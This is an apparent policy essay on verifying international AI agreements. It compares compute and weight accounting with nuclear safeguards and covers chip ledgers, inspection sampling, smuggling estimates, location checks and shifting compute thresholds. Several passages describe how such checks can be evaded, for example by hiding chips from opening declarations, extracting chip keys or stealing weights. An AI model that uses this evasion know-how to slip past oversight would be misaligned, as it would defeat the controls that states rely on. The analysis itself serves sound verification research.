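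In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models in cybersecurity, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It warned that this estimate did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models had made in April. The warning was reasonable, since the British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July and found it significantly below the newest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In October, the best open model on cyber tests was 6 to 7 months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

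All these lags run from one public release to another, so they leave out whatever the leading companies have built but not released. Even so, if an agreement required developers to declare and guard every model above a certain level of ability, an open model might reach that level within a year of the first closed one. The agreement could forbid publication, and a breach would be obvious, but nobody could recall the copies.

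### Abilities taken from another model's answers

A developer can also train its model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The practice is disputed when a company distills a competitor's model in violation of the terms of use.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published accusations of this kind in the months before Toner testified in April 2026. Anthropic's, the most detailed, attributed more than 16 million exchanges through over 24,000 accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Later in April, Michael Kratsios of the White House said that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence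 Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) went further. It named six companies, counted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) since late 2024, and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

Toner is more cautious and doubts that distillation is the only or even the main reason Chinese developers follow so closely. She warns against policies that assume they cannot innovate. She explains that distillation cannot copy a whole model and is useful only as one part of a longer training process. The quantities partly support her account. Developers train leading models on many trillions of words, so a few billion tokens would be a small addition, although carefully chosen answers may improve a model far more than the same amount of ordinary text.

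The agencies' advisory also has a problem with dates. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. According to the advisory, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which then fell well short of the leaders on the British and American cyber tests. If that is right, large-scale distillation still did not close the gap in cyber capabilities.

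Chips alone, however, don't explain how closely some AI companies follow the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, yet Z.ai's models trail by only months. Distillation, published research, recruitment and the followers' own inventions could all help, but outsiders cannot tell how much each contributes.

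A developer could declare which other models' answers it had trained on, and a seller could declare how many answers it had sold and to whom. Comparing these declarations is the closest equivalent for information to comparing shipper and receiver records in nuclear accounting. But the agencies describe Chinese companies buying access through intermediaries that conceal the real customer, so the seller's records may list the wrong buyer. The seller also wants to supply answers, since they are its product. Deciding whether a customer is distilling the model or just using it heavily requires a judgment about purpose, which can't be made by counting answers.

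### Ideas and the people who carry them

Companies' private methods for designing and training models are even harder to account for. Toner notes that such a secret may be only one or a few sentences long, and that researchers often take these secrets with them when they change employers. Other methods are published in papers that anyone can read. A good method can also reduce the number of chips needed for a model of a given ability.

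An AI agreement could require declarations of the location and general nature of research, as the Additional Protocol does. Papers, patents, job advertisements or former employees might reveal a project that a company had left out. But a company could describe every project truthfully and still omit the one sentence that mattered most, and it might not know which sentence that was. Inspectors would need to understand the research about as well as the researchers, who would be reluctant to explain it to a foreign official.

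### Fingerprints and guarded data centers

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is one partial substitute for a material balance. It is a short number that a standard formula computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 formula produces 256 bits, whether the file is a letter or a trillion parameters. In practice, nobody can reconstruct the file from its fingerprint or find a second file with the same one. A developer could therefore declare a model's fingerprint without revealing the model. An inspector could later compute the fingerprint of the file on the company's servers and check that it matches.

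A developer might show inspectors a harmless model and sell a different one. To prevent this, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests loading the weights into a trusted execution environment and checking that the same weights are there during testing and in use. This environment is a protected part of a processor that can be set to run only code that both sides have approved. The paper adds that existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand a well-resourced state.

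*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared uses of compute follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Fingerprints help with declared uses. Every exact copy of a model has the same fingerprint, so a match does not reveal how many copies exist. If someone trains a stolen copy a little further, its fingerprint no longer matches. Researchers have proposed looser fingerprints, based on statistical patterns in the weights or on a model's characteristic answers, which might survive such changes. These could show where a suspect copy came from, but only after an investigator had found it.

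The other substitute is to stop copies from getting out. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage imagines inspectors who visit the largest data centers and make sure, among other things, that nobody carries weights out on thumb drives. *Mechanisms to Verify* likewise proposes strong security to keep weights inside a data center, with close monitoring of the building.

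Limits on outgoing data would make such security easier to enforce. A limit of 10 megabits per second would lengthen the 13-minute transfer to a little over nine days. The same link could still carry around 300,000 tokens per second of ordinary answers, since a token of English text takes about four bytes. Because a 1-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, inspectors would also have to search people and equipment at the door.

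Such measures correspond to the seals and cameras of nuclear safeguards, and they could make theft much harder. But after a security failure, inspectors could not check for theft by measuring again, as they can with uranium, because the weights would still be in the data center even if someone had copied them. The weights would have to be guarded continuously, both during training, when developers save working copies, and afterward. Brundage also thinks that some dangerous changes in AI could take hours, minutes or even seconds, which would leave little time to act on an alarm.

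### Nuclear designs copied too

People can copy nuclear knowledge just as well as AI knowledge, although copying is sometimes presented as the difference between the two technologies. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, contrast technical knowledge, which people can copy indefinitely, with the finite and geographically concentrated raw materials of nuclear technology. They are comparing AI's knowledge with nuclear material, not with nuclear knowledge.

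The best-known case is Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, the European uranium enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. Urenco still had its drawings, and no material balance in the Netherlands showed a loss. Khan and a network of dealers later sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and Libya also received drawings of a nuclear weapon.

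The buyers still needed uranium, thousands of precisely made machines, and a plant to run them in. Iran obtained its first centrifuge drawings in 1987 and did not run thousands of centrifuges until about twenty years later. Libya gave up its program in 2003 without a working enrichment plant. Safeguards could still work after designs spread because anyone who used a design had to handle material that inspectors could measure, or build something large enough to notice.

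Supporters of chip-based agreements can likewise reply that copied weights are useless without chips, so an agreement could count the hardware instead of tracking the files. This reply is sound if running a stolen model takes hardware comparable to what was used to train it.

### The hardware a copy needs

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. It mainly requires enough memory to hold the weights, with some room to work. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of which take up only four bits each. AMD (2026) gives the file size as about 1.56 terabytes and runs the model on eight of its own chips. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, a popular program for running models, reports that the model barely fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the earlier B200s. All of these setups need only one or two servers, each small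 enough to fit in a rack.

Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, also runs on 16 chips. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on faster training methods, assumes K2 was trained on 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek used for its V3 model. On that assumption, training K2 took 128 times as many chips as running a copy does.

Training compute depends on how long the chips run as well as how many there are. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and assumes, as in the earlier example, chips that can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and run at 40 percent of that rate. Epoch AI labels its estimates for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 as speculative.

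| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 2,048 chips | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 59 days | 21 years |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 years | 330 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 19 years | 2,500 years |

A group with 16 chips could not train any of these models in a useful time, but it could run a stolen or downloaded model of Kimi K2's size on the day it got the file. In this respect weights are more like enriched uranium than a centrifuge drawing, because the expensive processing is done and whoever takes the file gets the finished product. Unlike uranium, weights can be copied, so the original holder can still have them after a theft.

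The reply is still partly right, because two servers have limited capacity. vLLM measured a top speed of 370 tokens per second for a single user of Kimi K3 on 16 chips, or about 32 million tokens a day. Two servers can handle many users at once, each at a lower speed, but a state would need thousands of chips to serve a stolen model to its whole civil service or run tens of thousands of agents in parallel. Counting hardware could limit that kind of use.

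For some dangerous purposes, though, two servers are more than enough. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt was allowed 100 million tokens. A single stream at vLLM's top speed would generate that many in just over three days. A real attempt would be quicker, because many of the tokens are text the model reads, and it reads faster than it writes. AISI estimated the cost of one such run with the open model GLM-5.2 at $46.

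Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. That scope covers the training and mass deployment of leading models, but a stolen copy on 16 chips falls well outside it. Lowering the threshold to 16 chips would bring in many universities and ordinary businesses, and even that threshold might soon be too high. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. *Mechanisms to Verify* expects agreements to cover only processors classed as AI chips, so the card in a gaming computer would probably not be counted.

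## Keeping a ledger of AI chips

An agreement that gave up on tracking weights could still account for the chips that train and run models. The books would follow the same pattern as the fuel plant's:

opening stock + chips made − exports − verified scrap = chips that inspectors should find

The table gives one year's figures for an imaginary country that makes its own chips, and lists who could supply or check each entry. A country that buys chips abroad would also add its imports to the ledger.

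| Entry | Chips | Who could supply or check the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000,000 | Owners, data-center operators, sellers with old invoices |
| Chips made | + 600,000 | Chip foundry, packager, memory supplier |
| Exports | − 350,000 | Server maker, customs at both ends, foreign buyer |
| Verified scrap | − 20,000 | Owner, with inspectors present |
| Chips that inspectors should find | 1,230,000 | |
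| Chips that they count | 1,229,000 | Inspectors |
| Missing | 1,000 | |

A gap of 1,000 in a chip ledger means that 1,000 chips are missing. Chips are counted individually, like sealed fuel assemblies, so measurement error can't conceal a theft and inspectors need no alarm threshold. Each chip can also have its own number, which lets inspectors ask the owner what happened to a specific missing chip. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a server being away for repair.

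### Agreeing on what to count

The count is exact only if everyone means the same thing by a chip. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs outside China. Epoch AI takes this to mean three million, because each Blackwell GPU contains two pieces of silicon and Huang was counting the pieces. If a seller's invoices used one unit and a state's ledger used the other, the totals would differ by a factor of two even if both parties reported honestly.

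The ledger would also have to record each chip's model, just as nuclear accounts record the weight of uranium-235 as well as total uranium. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, converts models into "H100-equivalents" by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second. The Nvidia H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. On this scale Nvidia's B200 counts as about 2.5 and its older A100 as 0.3. The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules, counts as 0.15.

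If an operator replaced 1,000 B200s with 1,000 A100s, the number of chips would stay the same, but their combined capacity would fall from about 2,500 H100-equivalents to about 300. Converting chips to H100-equivalents is cruder than measuring isotopes, because it relies on specifications, which can differ from real performance.

### Few makers and a few large owners

AI chips are much easier to track because so few manufacturers can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, and predicts that tracking a few critical machines, such as the lithography equipment that prints the finest circuits, could prevent secret production for years. Five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, and Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's share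 at over 60 percent.

Several companies help make each accelerator, so inspectors could compare their records. A foundry prints many chips on each silicon wafer and knows how many wafers it has processed. Testing shows how many of the chips work. A packager then mounts the working chips next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which other companies make.

Suppose an accelerator needs eight memory stacks. If the memory supplier delivers 8.4 million stacks, the packager can make at most 1.05 million accelerators. If the packager reports making only 900,000, those would use 7.2 million stacks. Allowing for another 3 percent of the delivery spoiled in assembly, about 950,000 stacks remain, enough for nearly 120,000 accelerators. Inspectors could look for those stacks in the packager's storeroom. Epoch AI already makes a rough version of this comparison from outside. Its *AI chip components documentation*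 describes how its researchers calculate the memory, packaging and wafers implied by their sales estimates, and compare the results with industry estimates of supply.

These records are more reliable on how many chips exist than on where they go. FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for tighter controls, cites an investigation of the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. Some of TSMC's advanced chips turned up inside Huawei's Ascend 910B processor. Even if TSMC had counted those chips correctly, it could have recorded the wrong final customer.

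After packaging, companies such as Dell and Supermicro build many of Nvidia's accelerators into servers. Their sales records could link each accelerator to a server and each server to a buyer. Customs records offer another check, but they may list a shipment as servers without giving the number of accelerators inside.

Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. An inspectorate could therefore cover most of the total by dealing with five American companies.

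The concentration in manufacturing may not last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that this concentration makes hardware controls practical, but that the time left to use it is shrinking and some of the technology for those controls is still years away.

### How many chips inspectors would check

Inspectors would not have to look at every chip. Suppose a company lists 100,000 accelerators and 1,000 of them are gone. The formula for sampling uranium drums works here as well. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap, β is 0.05, and

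n = 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,000)) ≈ 300

The sample has to be much larger if fewer chips are missing:

| Missing from a list of 100,000 | Chips to check |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 2,950 |
| 16 | 17,100 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

Sixteen chips are enough to run a stolen copy of Kimi K2. Inspectors would need to check about a sixth of the company's stock to have a good chance of noticing that sixteen were missing.

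Even the random sample of 2,950 chips would be spread across about 2,600 of the company's 12,500 servers, which hold eight chips each. At ten minutes a server, checking them would take about 430 hours, slightly more than the 50 inspector-days a year that INFCIRC/153 allows for routine inspection of a reactor.

A longer list needs a larger sample only if inspectors are looking for a fixed number of missing chips. A sample of about 300 will reveal a 1 percent loss whether the list has 100,000 entries or 10 million, but to find a gap of 1,000 chips in a list of 10 million, inspectors would have to check about 30,000. Chips have no equivalent of the significant quantity, so the parties would have to choose how many missing chips an inspection should be able to detect.

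Inspectors would also need the complete list of chip identifiers before the first visit. Without it, a company could move the same chips from site to site ahead of the inspectors, as a nuclear operator might borrow drums from another plant. If every chip has one genuine identifier, inspectors will notice when the same identifier appears at two sites.

### Identity, scrap and borders

The sampling calculation assumes that the inspector can tell whether the listed chip is really there. A serial number printed on a label, casing or circuit board stays behind if someone removes the working silicon. At a nuclear plant, inspectors can measure the radiation from a drum as well as read its label. The equivalent for a chip would be to switch it on and have it do something only the genuine part could do.

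Some accelerators can already do this in principle. The H100 contains a private key, a secret number it can use to sign a reply to a challenge. Anyone can check the signature without learning the key. But *Mechanisms to Verify* warns that it is unclear how well Nvidia has protected this key. If a state extracted it, another device could pass for the chip. Checking keys is also more intrusive than reading labels, because the machines must be running and inspectors must send them data.

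Scrapped chips pose a problem similar to nuclear waste, since an owner could write off a working chip as broken and keep using it elsewhere. If 3 percent of the company's 100,000 chips failed each year, it would report 3,000 failures, and adding 1,000 false ones would be a large increase but perhaps a believable one. Inspectors could insist on checking each failed chip's identity and watching it being crushed. A chip should come off the ledger only after inspectors have seen it destroyed.

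A chip may still work after its owner retires it. Epoch AI considers a lifespan of three to six years likely, but a chip that is no longer worth the electricity to a large company may be valuable to someone else. An owner who sells old accelerators would have to report the buyer, and the buyer would have to report receiving them. Otherwise, a large second-hand market could develop without being recorded in the ledger.

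*Mechanisms to Verify* says that lost or stolen chips would probably be hard to locate, because a server full of accelerators looks much like any other server. Plutonium, by contrast, emits radiation that a detector at a border may register.

### Chips that companies sold before any ledger

Companies bought millions of AI chips before anyone kept a central register, so the opening inventory would be among the least reliable entries in the ledger. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, using data that ended around October 2025 for Nvidia, the largest seller. A later Epoch AI report on smuggling implies about 22 million at the end of 2025. At those totals, a 1 percent error in the opening inventory would be 150,000 to 220,000 H100-equivalents.

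Under the assumptions of the earlier training table, 150,000 chips would take about 96 days to do all the computation that went into training Grok 4. They would need fast connections between them and an owner with the skill to use them. Still, an error that would be acceptable in most industrial statistics could hide the hardware for one of the largest training runs of 2025.

The stock has grown a lot since then. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock has grown at the same rate, it is now around 50 million H100-equivalents, and 1 percent of it is half a million.

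Nobody outside the industry can estimate the stock to within 1 percent. The top of most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals is about twice the bottom. Its estimates for Nvidia are the most certain, because Nvidia publishes its revenue and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given chip totals. Yet Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million chips of the older Hopper generation, where Huang reported 4 million, and 2.54 million Blackwells, where he reported 3 million. The Blackwell difference is 460,000 chips, or up to 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI suggests that it may have misjudged prices or how revenue divides between chip models.

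Sellers could produce a much better count by opening their records. Nvidia knows how many accelerators it has shipped and to which direct customers, and those customers know where they installed the chips or to whom they resold them. An agreement could require each buyer to account for every chip a seller has invoiced to it. This would work well for a company that still has the 100,000 accelerators it bought, but much less well for chips that have passed through several dealers.

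Any chips left out of the opening inventory could stay out permanently. If a country has 1.15 million accelerators and declares 1 million, inspectors could count all 1 million every year and conclude that nothing is missing, because the other 150,000 were never declared. Nuclear accounts have the same weakness, as Iraq demonstrated, but a state that hides uranium still has to build plants to process it, while hidden accelerators are already finished products.

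Growth reduces this problem in relative terms. If the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold each year, chips that predate the ledger will account for 40 percent of the world's computing power after one year, 16 percent after two and 6 percent after three. But the 150,000 hidden chips would be as powerful as before, and better training methods could make them more useful.

### How many chips have gone astray

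American export controls have tested how well anyone can track chips after they are sold. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2025. As Ansari points out, the rules assume that someone can check who ends up using a chip and whether it has passed through a third country, but provide no way to do so.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's. The estimate excludes chips abroad that Chinese customers rent remotely.

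The researchers reached this figure in two ways. For the first estimate, they used court cases and press reports to count chips that had left legitimate supply chains, and found almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this total to allow for allegations that might be false and shipments that might not have arrived, then raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell and added an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers, which gave about 700,000.

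Both calculations depend on numbers that nobody knows well. For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI assumes, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators have detected about a quarter of the trade. It considers 10 to 80 percent plausible, and the estimated total would be eight times as large at 10 percent as at 80 percent. For the 2024 resale estimate, it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

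Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist published another estimate for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Aqib Zakaria published one for ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology. The table shows all three estimates, taken from Epoch AI's comparison, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
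| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The intervals overlap, but the estimates support each other less than independent ones would, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS. The number of chips is also more certain than their total computing power. Epoch AI's central count is about 25% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its figure in H100-equivalents is almost 50% higher because it assumes that more of the smuggled chips were Blackwells.

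In the largest prosecution, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company, which sent them on toward China. Epoch AI estimates that these servers contained roughly 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment states that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, and other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion total did. A plea deal involving the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100-class chips that authorities believe arrived in China. Epoch AI's database also lists cases involving Aperia (about 10,000 chips), Li Ming (5,600), ALX Solutions (1,600) and Janford Realtor (400). Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations in the database.

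One case closely resembles a material balance. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's data centers and found the equivalent of about 86,000, which leaves a gap of about 50,000 chips, or 37 percent of the imports. Checking a sample of 20 chips from the full list would almost certainly have revealed a gap that large. But the gap does not show where the chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

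Smuggled chips would also complicate an opening declaration. Selling them is legal inside China, according to Epoch AI, so a Chinese owner might not fear its own government, but the owner might still expect American investigators to use the serial numbers to trace its suppliers. To get a complete inventory, an agreement might have to bar its use in prosecutions, which the US government would find hard to accept.

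### Chips from Chinese factories

Better American export records would not cover the accelerators that China makes itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei sold about 1.25 million Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025, equivalent to about 710,000 H100s, which is slightly more than the central estimate for smuggling. The figure comes from outside analysts, and Epoch AI calls its margins of error "relatively unprincipled" because it has no revenue data to check them against. Its entries are identical for most quarters of each year, so they probably reflect an annual guess more than a count.

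Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025, China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and its own production. Huawei's chips make up more than half of that. Smuggled chips bring the total to about 1.9 million, so a perfect record of legal exports to China would have covered at most around a quarter of the country's capacity.

To include the rest, inspectors would need access to Chinese foundries, packagers and memory suppliers, just as Chinese inspectors would want access to those that supply Nvidia. The same comparisons between wafers, memory and finished chips should work for both supply chains. Without these comparisons, China could declare any production figure consistent with what outsiders knew.

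### Registries and location checks

The simplest way to keep the ledger up to date is a registry. In the version *Mechanisms to Verify* describes, owners and data-center operators report which chips they have and where, and each sale moves a chip to the new owner's account. Inspectors visit a random sample, and cameras watch for removals between visits. The paper rates a registry as highly feasible and estimates that governments could set one up in less than a year. Both judgments apply to the technical side, since the paper assumes strong political support and describes access for foreign inspectors as likely to be difficult to negotiate.

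Location verification would let a chip's owner prove roughly where it is without a visit. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply comes back within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometers, because the signal had to travel both ways. The owner could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not closer, as long as the key was secure.

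A chip's reply doesn't show who is using it or what it is computing. A chip that doesn't reply hasn't necessarily been smuggled, since it may be in storage or in a secure building with no outside connection. But inspectors could look first for the chips that don't reply, instead of sampling from the whole list.

Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on H100s. Making such a check work on a cooperative owner's machine is much easier than making it withstand a government with physical possession of the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify* estimates that new chips with strong enough protection will take at least two years. It suggests a quicker alternative, which is to enclose a separate security processor with an existing accelerator in a tamper-proof case. This might take one or two years to develop and another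 year to produce and install, but engineers could only fit it to existing chips that someone had located through owners' reports, intelligence work or whistleblowers.

Ansari argues for a more modest standard, in which tampering with governance hardware must leave evidence but need not be impossible. The IAEA's seals work the same way. This seems sensible for a ledger if inspectors can visit often enough to see the evidence and the parties agree on what a broken enclosure means.

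The main U.S. proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced. Its requirements have changed from draft to draft. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July, would have accepted on-site audits, certification by an American company that kept control of the chips, or location checks based on signal delay. An August 2025 amendment text (House Rules Committee, 2025) would have required location verification for chips before export, starting within a year of enactment. Huizenga's June amendment (2026) begins more cautiously, by telling the government to assess which mechanisms could reliably detect diversion and how to encourage companies to adopt them.

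The House Foreign Affairs Committee has advanced a version of the act. In July 2026 the act's supporters expected the Senate to include it in the annual defense bill (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On 3 December Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls for that bill (The Washington Sun, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, 2026), so mandatory location checks remained a proposal.

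Opponents worry mainly about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that location features would create new weaknesses in the chips and the systems that depend on them. Nvidia has objected to backdoors, kill switches and spyware. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill expressly does not require a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside an approved area). This answers the objection to kill switches but only part of the concern about new weaknesses, since attackers can probe any software that replies to outside challenges. How serious that risk is depends on the design, which the bill mostly leaves open.

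The act would also cover the wrong chips for an international ledger. The August 2025 text applies to accelerators that leave the United States or change hands abroad. But according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. China would have little reason to open its foundries and data centers to inspectors in return for a record of American exports.

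## Why no fixed number of chips marks the danger point

With a good chip ledger, inspectors could find that 1,000 accelerators were missing, but they would not know whether 1,000 was a dangerous number. Nuclear inspectors can compare a shortfall with the significant quantity, which depends on how much fissile material a chain reaction needs. A better bomb design can reduce that amount only within limits set by nuclear physics, and the IAEA has used much the same figures for decades.

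The AI counterpart would be the amount of hardware needed to make a dangerous model, and nobody knows what that amount is. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants to halt work on AI far smarter than humans. Their treaty would limit compute because no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and they call their numbers guesses that need further study.

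### From chips to training compute

A chip is a capacity to calculate. The compute that goes into a model is that capacity multiplied by time:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Peak speed is the most FLOP per second that one chip can perform. Utilization is the share of that peak that chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend some time waiting for data or for each other.

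The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40 percent utilization, performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days, or 2,900 for 1,000 days.

One declared inventory also fits many different outcomes. A company that truthfully declares 10,000 such chips could do any of the following:

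| Use of the 10,000 chips | FLOP in the largest training run |
|---|---|
| Answering customers' requests all year | 0 |
| Twelve separate runs of 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| One run of 100 days | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| One run of a year | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| One run of two years | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |

The count does at least limit how much computation is possible. Even at full utilization, 10,000 of these chips could perform at most 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

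The ceiling depends on the type of arithmetic, because an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization, and calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Under the table's assumptions, the same chips would take 18 days and five years, respectively.

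Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense for companies, and at that length 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 10,700 chips. A slow run is a disadvantage largely because competitors overtake it with newer chips and methods. If an agreement had stopped those competitors, a secret project could take longer and reach the same total with fewer chips.

### Faster chips

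The same number of chips represents more computing power each year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the accelerators Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026. Shipments rose 65 percent from the previous quarter, but the total computing power shipped doubled. A thousand TPUs missing from the later quarter's shipments would therefore represent about a fifth more computing power than a thousand missing from the earlier quarter's.

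Counting in H100-equivalents corrects for much of this, but the conversion is based only on arithmetic speed. Memory and the connections between chips also matter, especially for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A ledger in H100-equivalents would have recorded only the smaller increase.

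Computing power is also getting cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. After two years at that rate, a fixed budget buys 2.2 times as much computing power.

### Better training methods

Better methods and data reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. This probably changes the meaning of a threshold more than faster chips do, but estimates of how fast the required compute falls differ enormously.

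The most cited estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 fitted a statistical model to 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a little under a threefold reduction each year. Their data covered only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

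Aaron Scher, who also worked on the MIRI draft, used a simpler method in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, he found the least training compute any model had used to reach it so far, and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold.

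A critic attributed most of this to two wasteful models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, but withdrew the point after Scher removed them and still got 16-fold and 44-fold. Other objections are harder to dismiss. Results for single score levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold, newer models may be tuned to the benchmarks, and many of them use more computing for each answer. Still, the critic's own forecast for one score level implied a 13-fold fall in a year. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200.

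Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares these and other studies and estimates a gain of about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50, but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Much of the gain may come from better training data, including text written by stronger models.

Scher distinguishes progress at the frontier from catching up, which means reaching an ability that somebody else already has. The catch-up rate matters more for a chip threshold because inspectors need to know how soon a small cluster could repeat what a large one did. Catching up is probably faster than frontier progress, since followers can learn from the leaders' published methods and their models' answers. Followers would gain less this way if an agreement halted the leaders.

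### The price of using a model

The largest recent figure for falling costs measures the cost of using AI models. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

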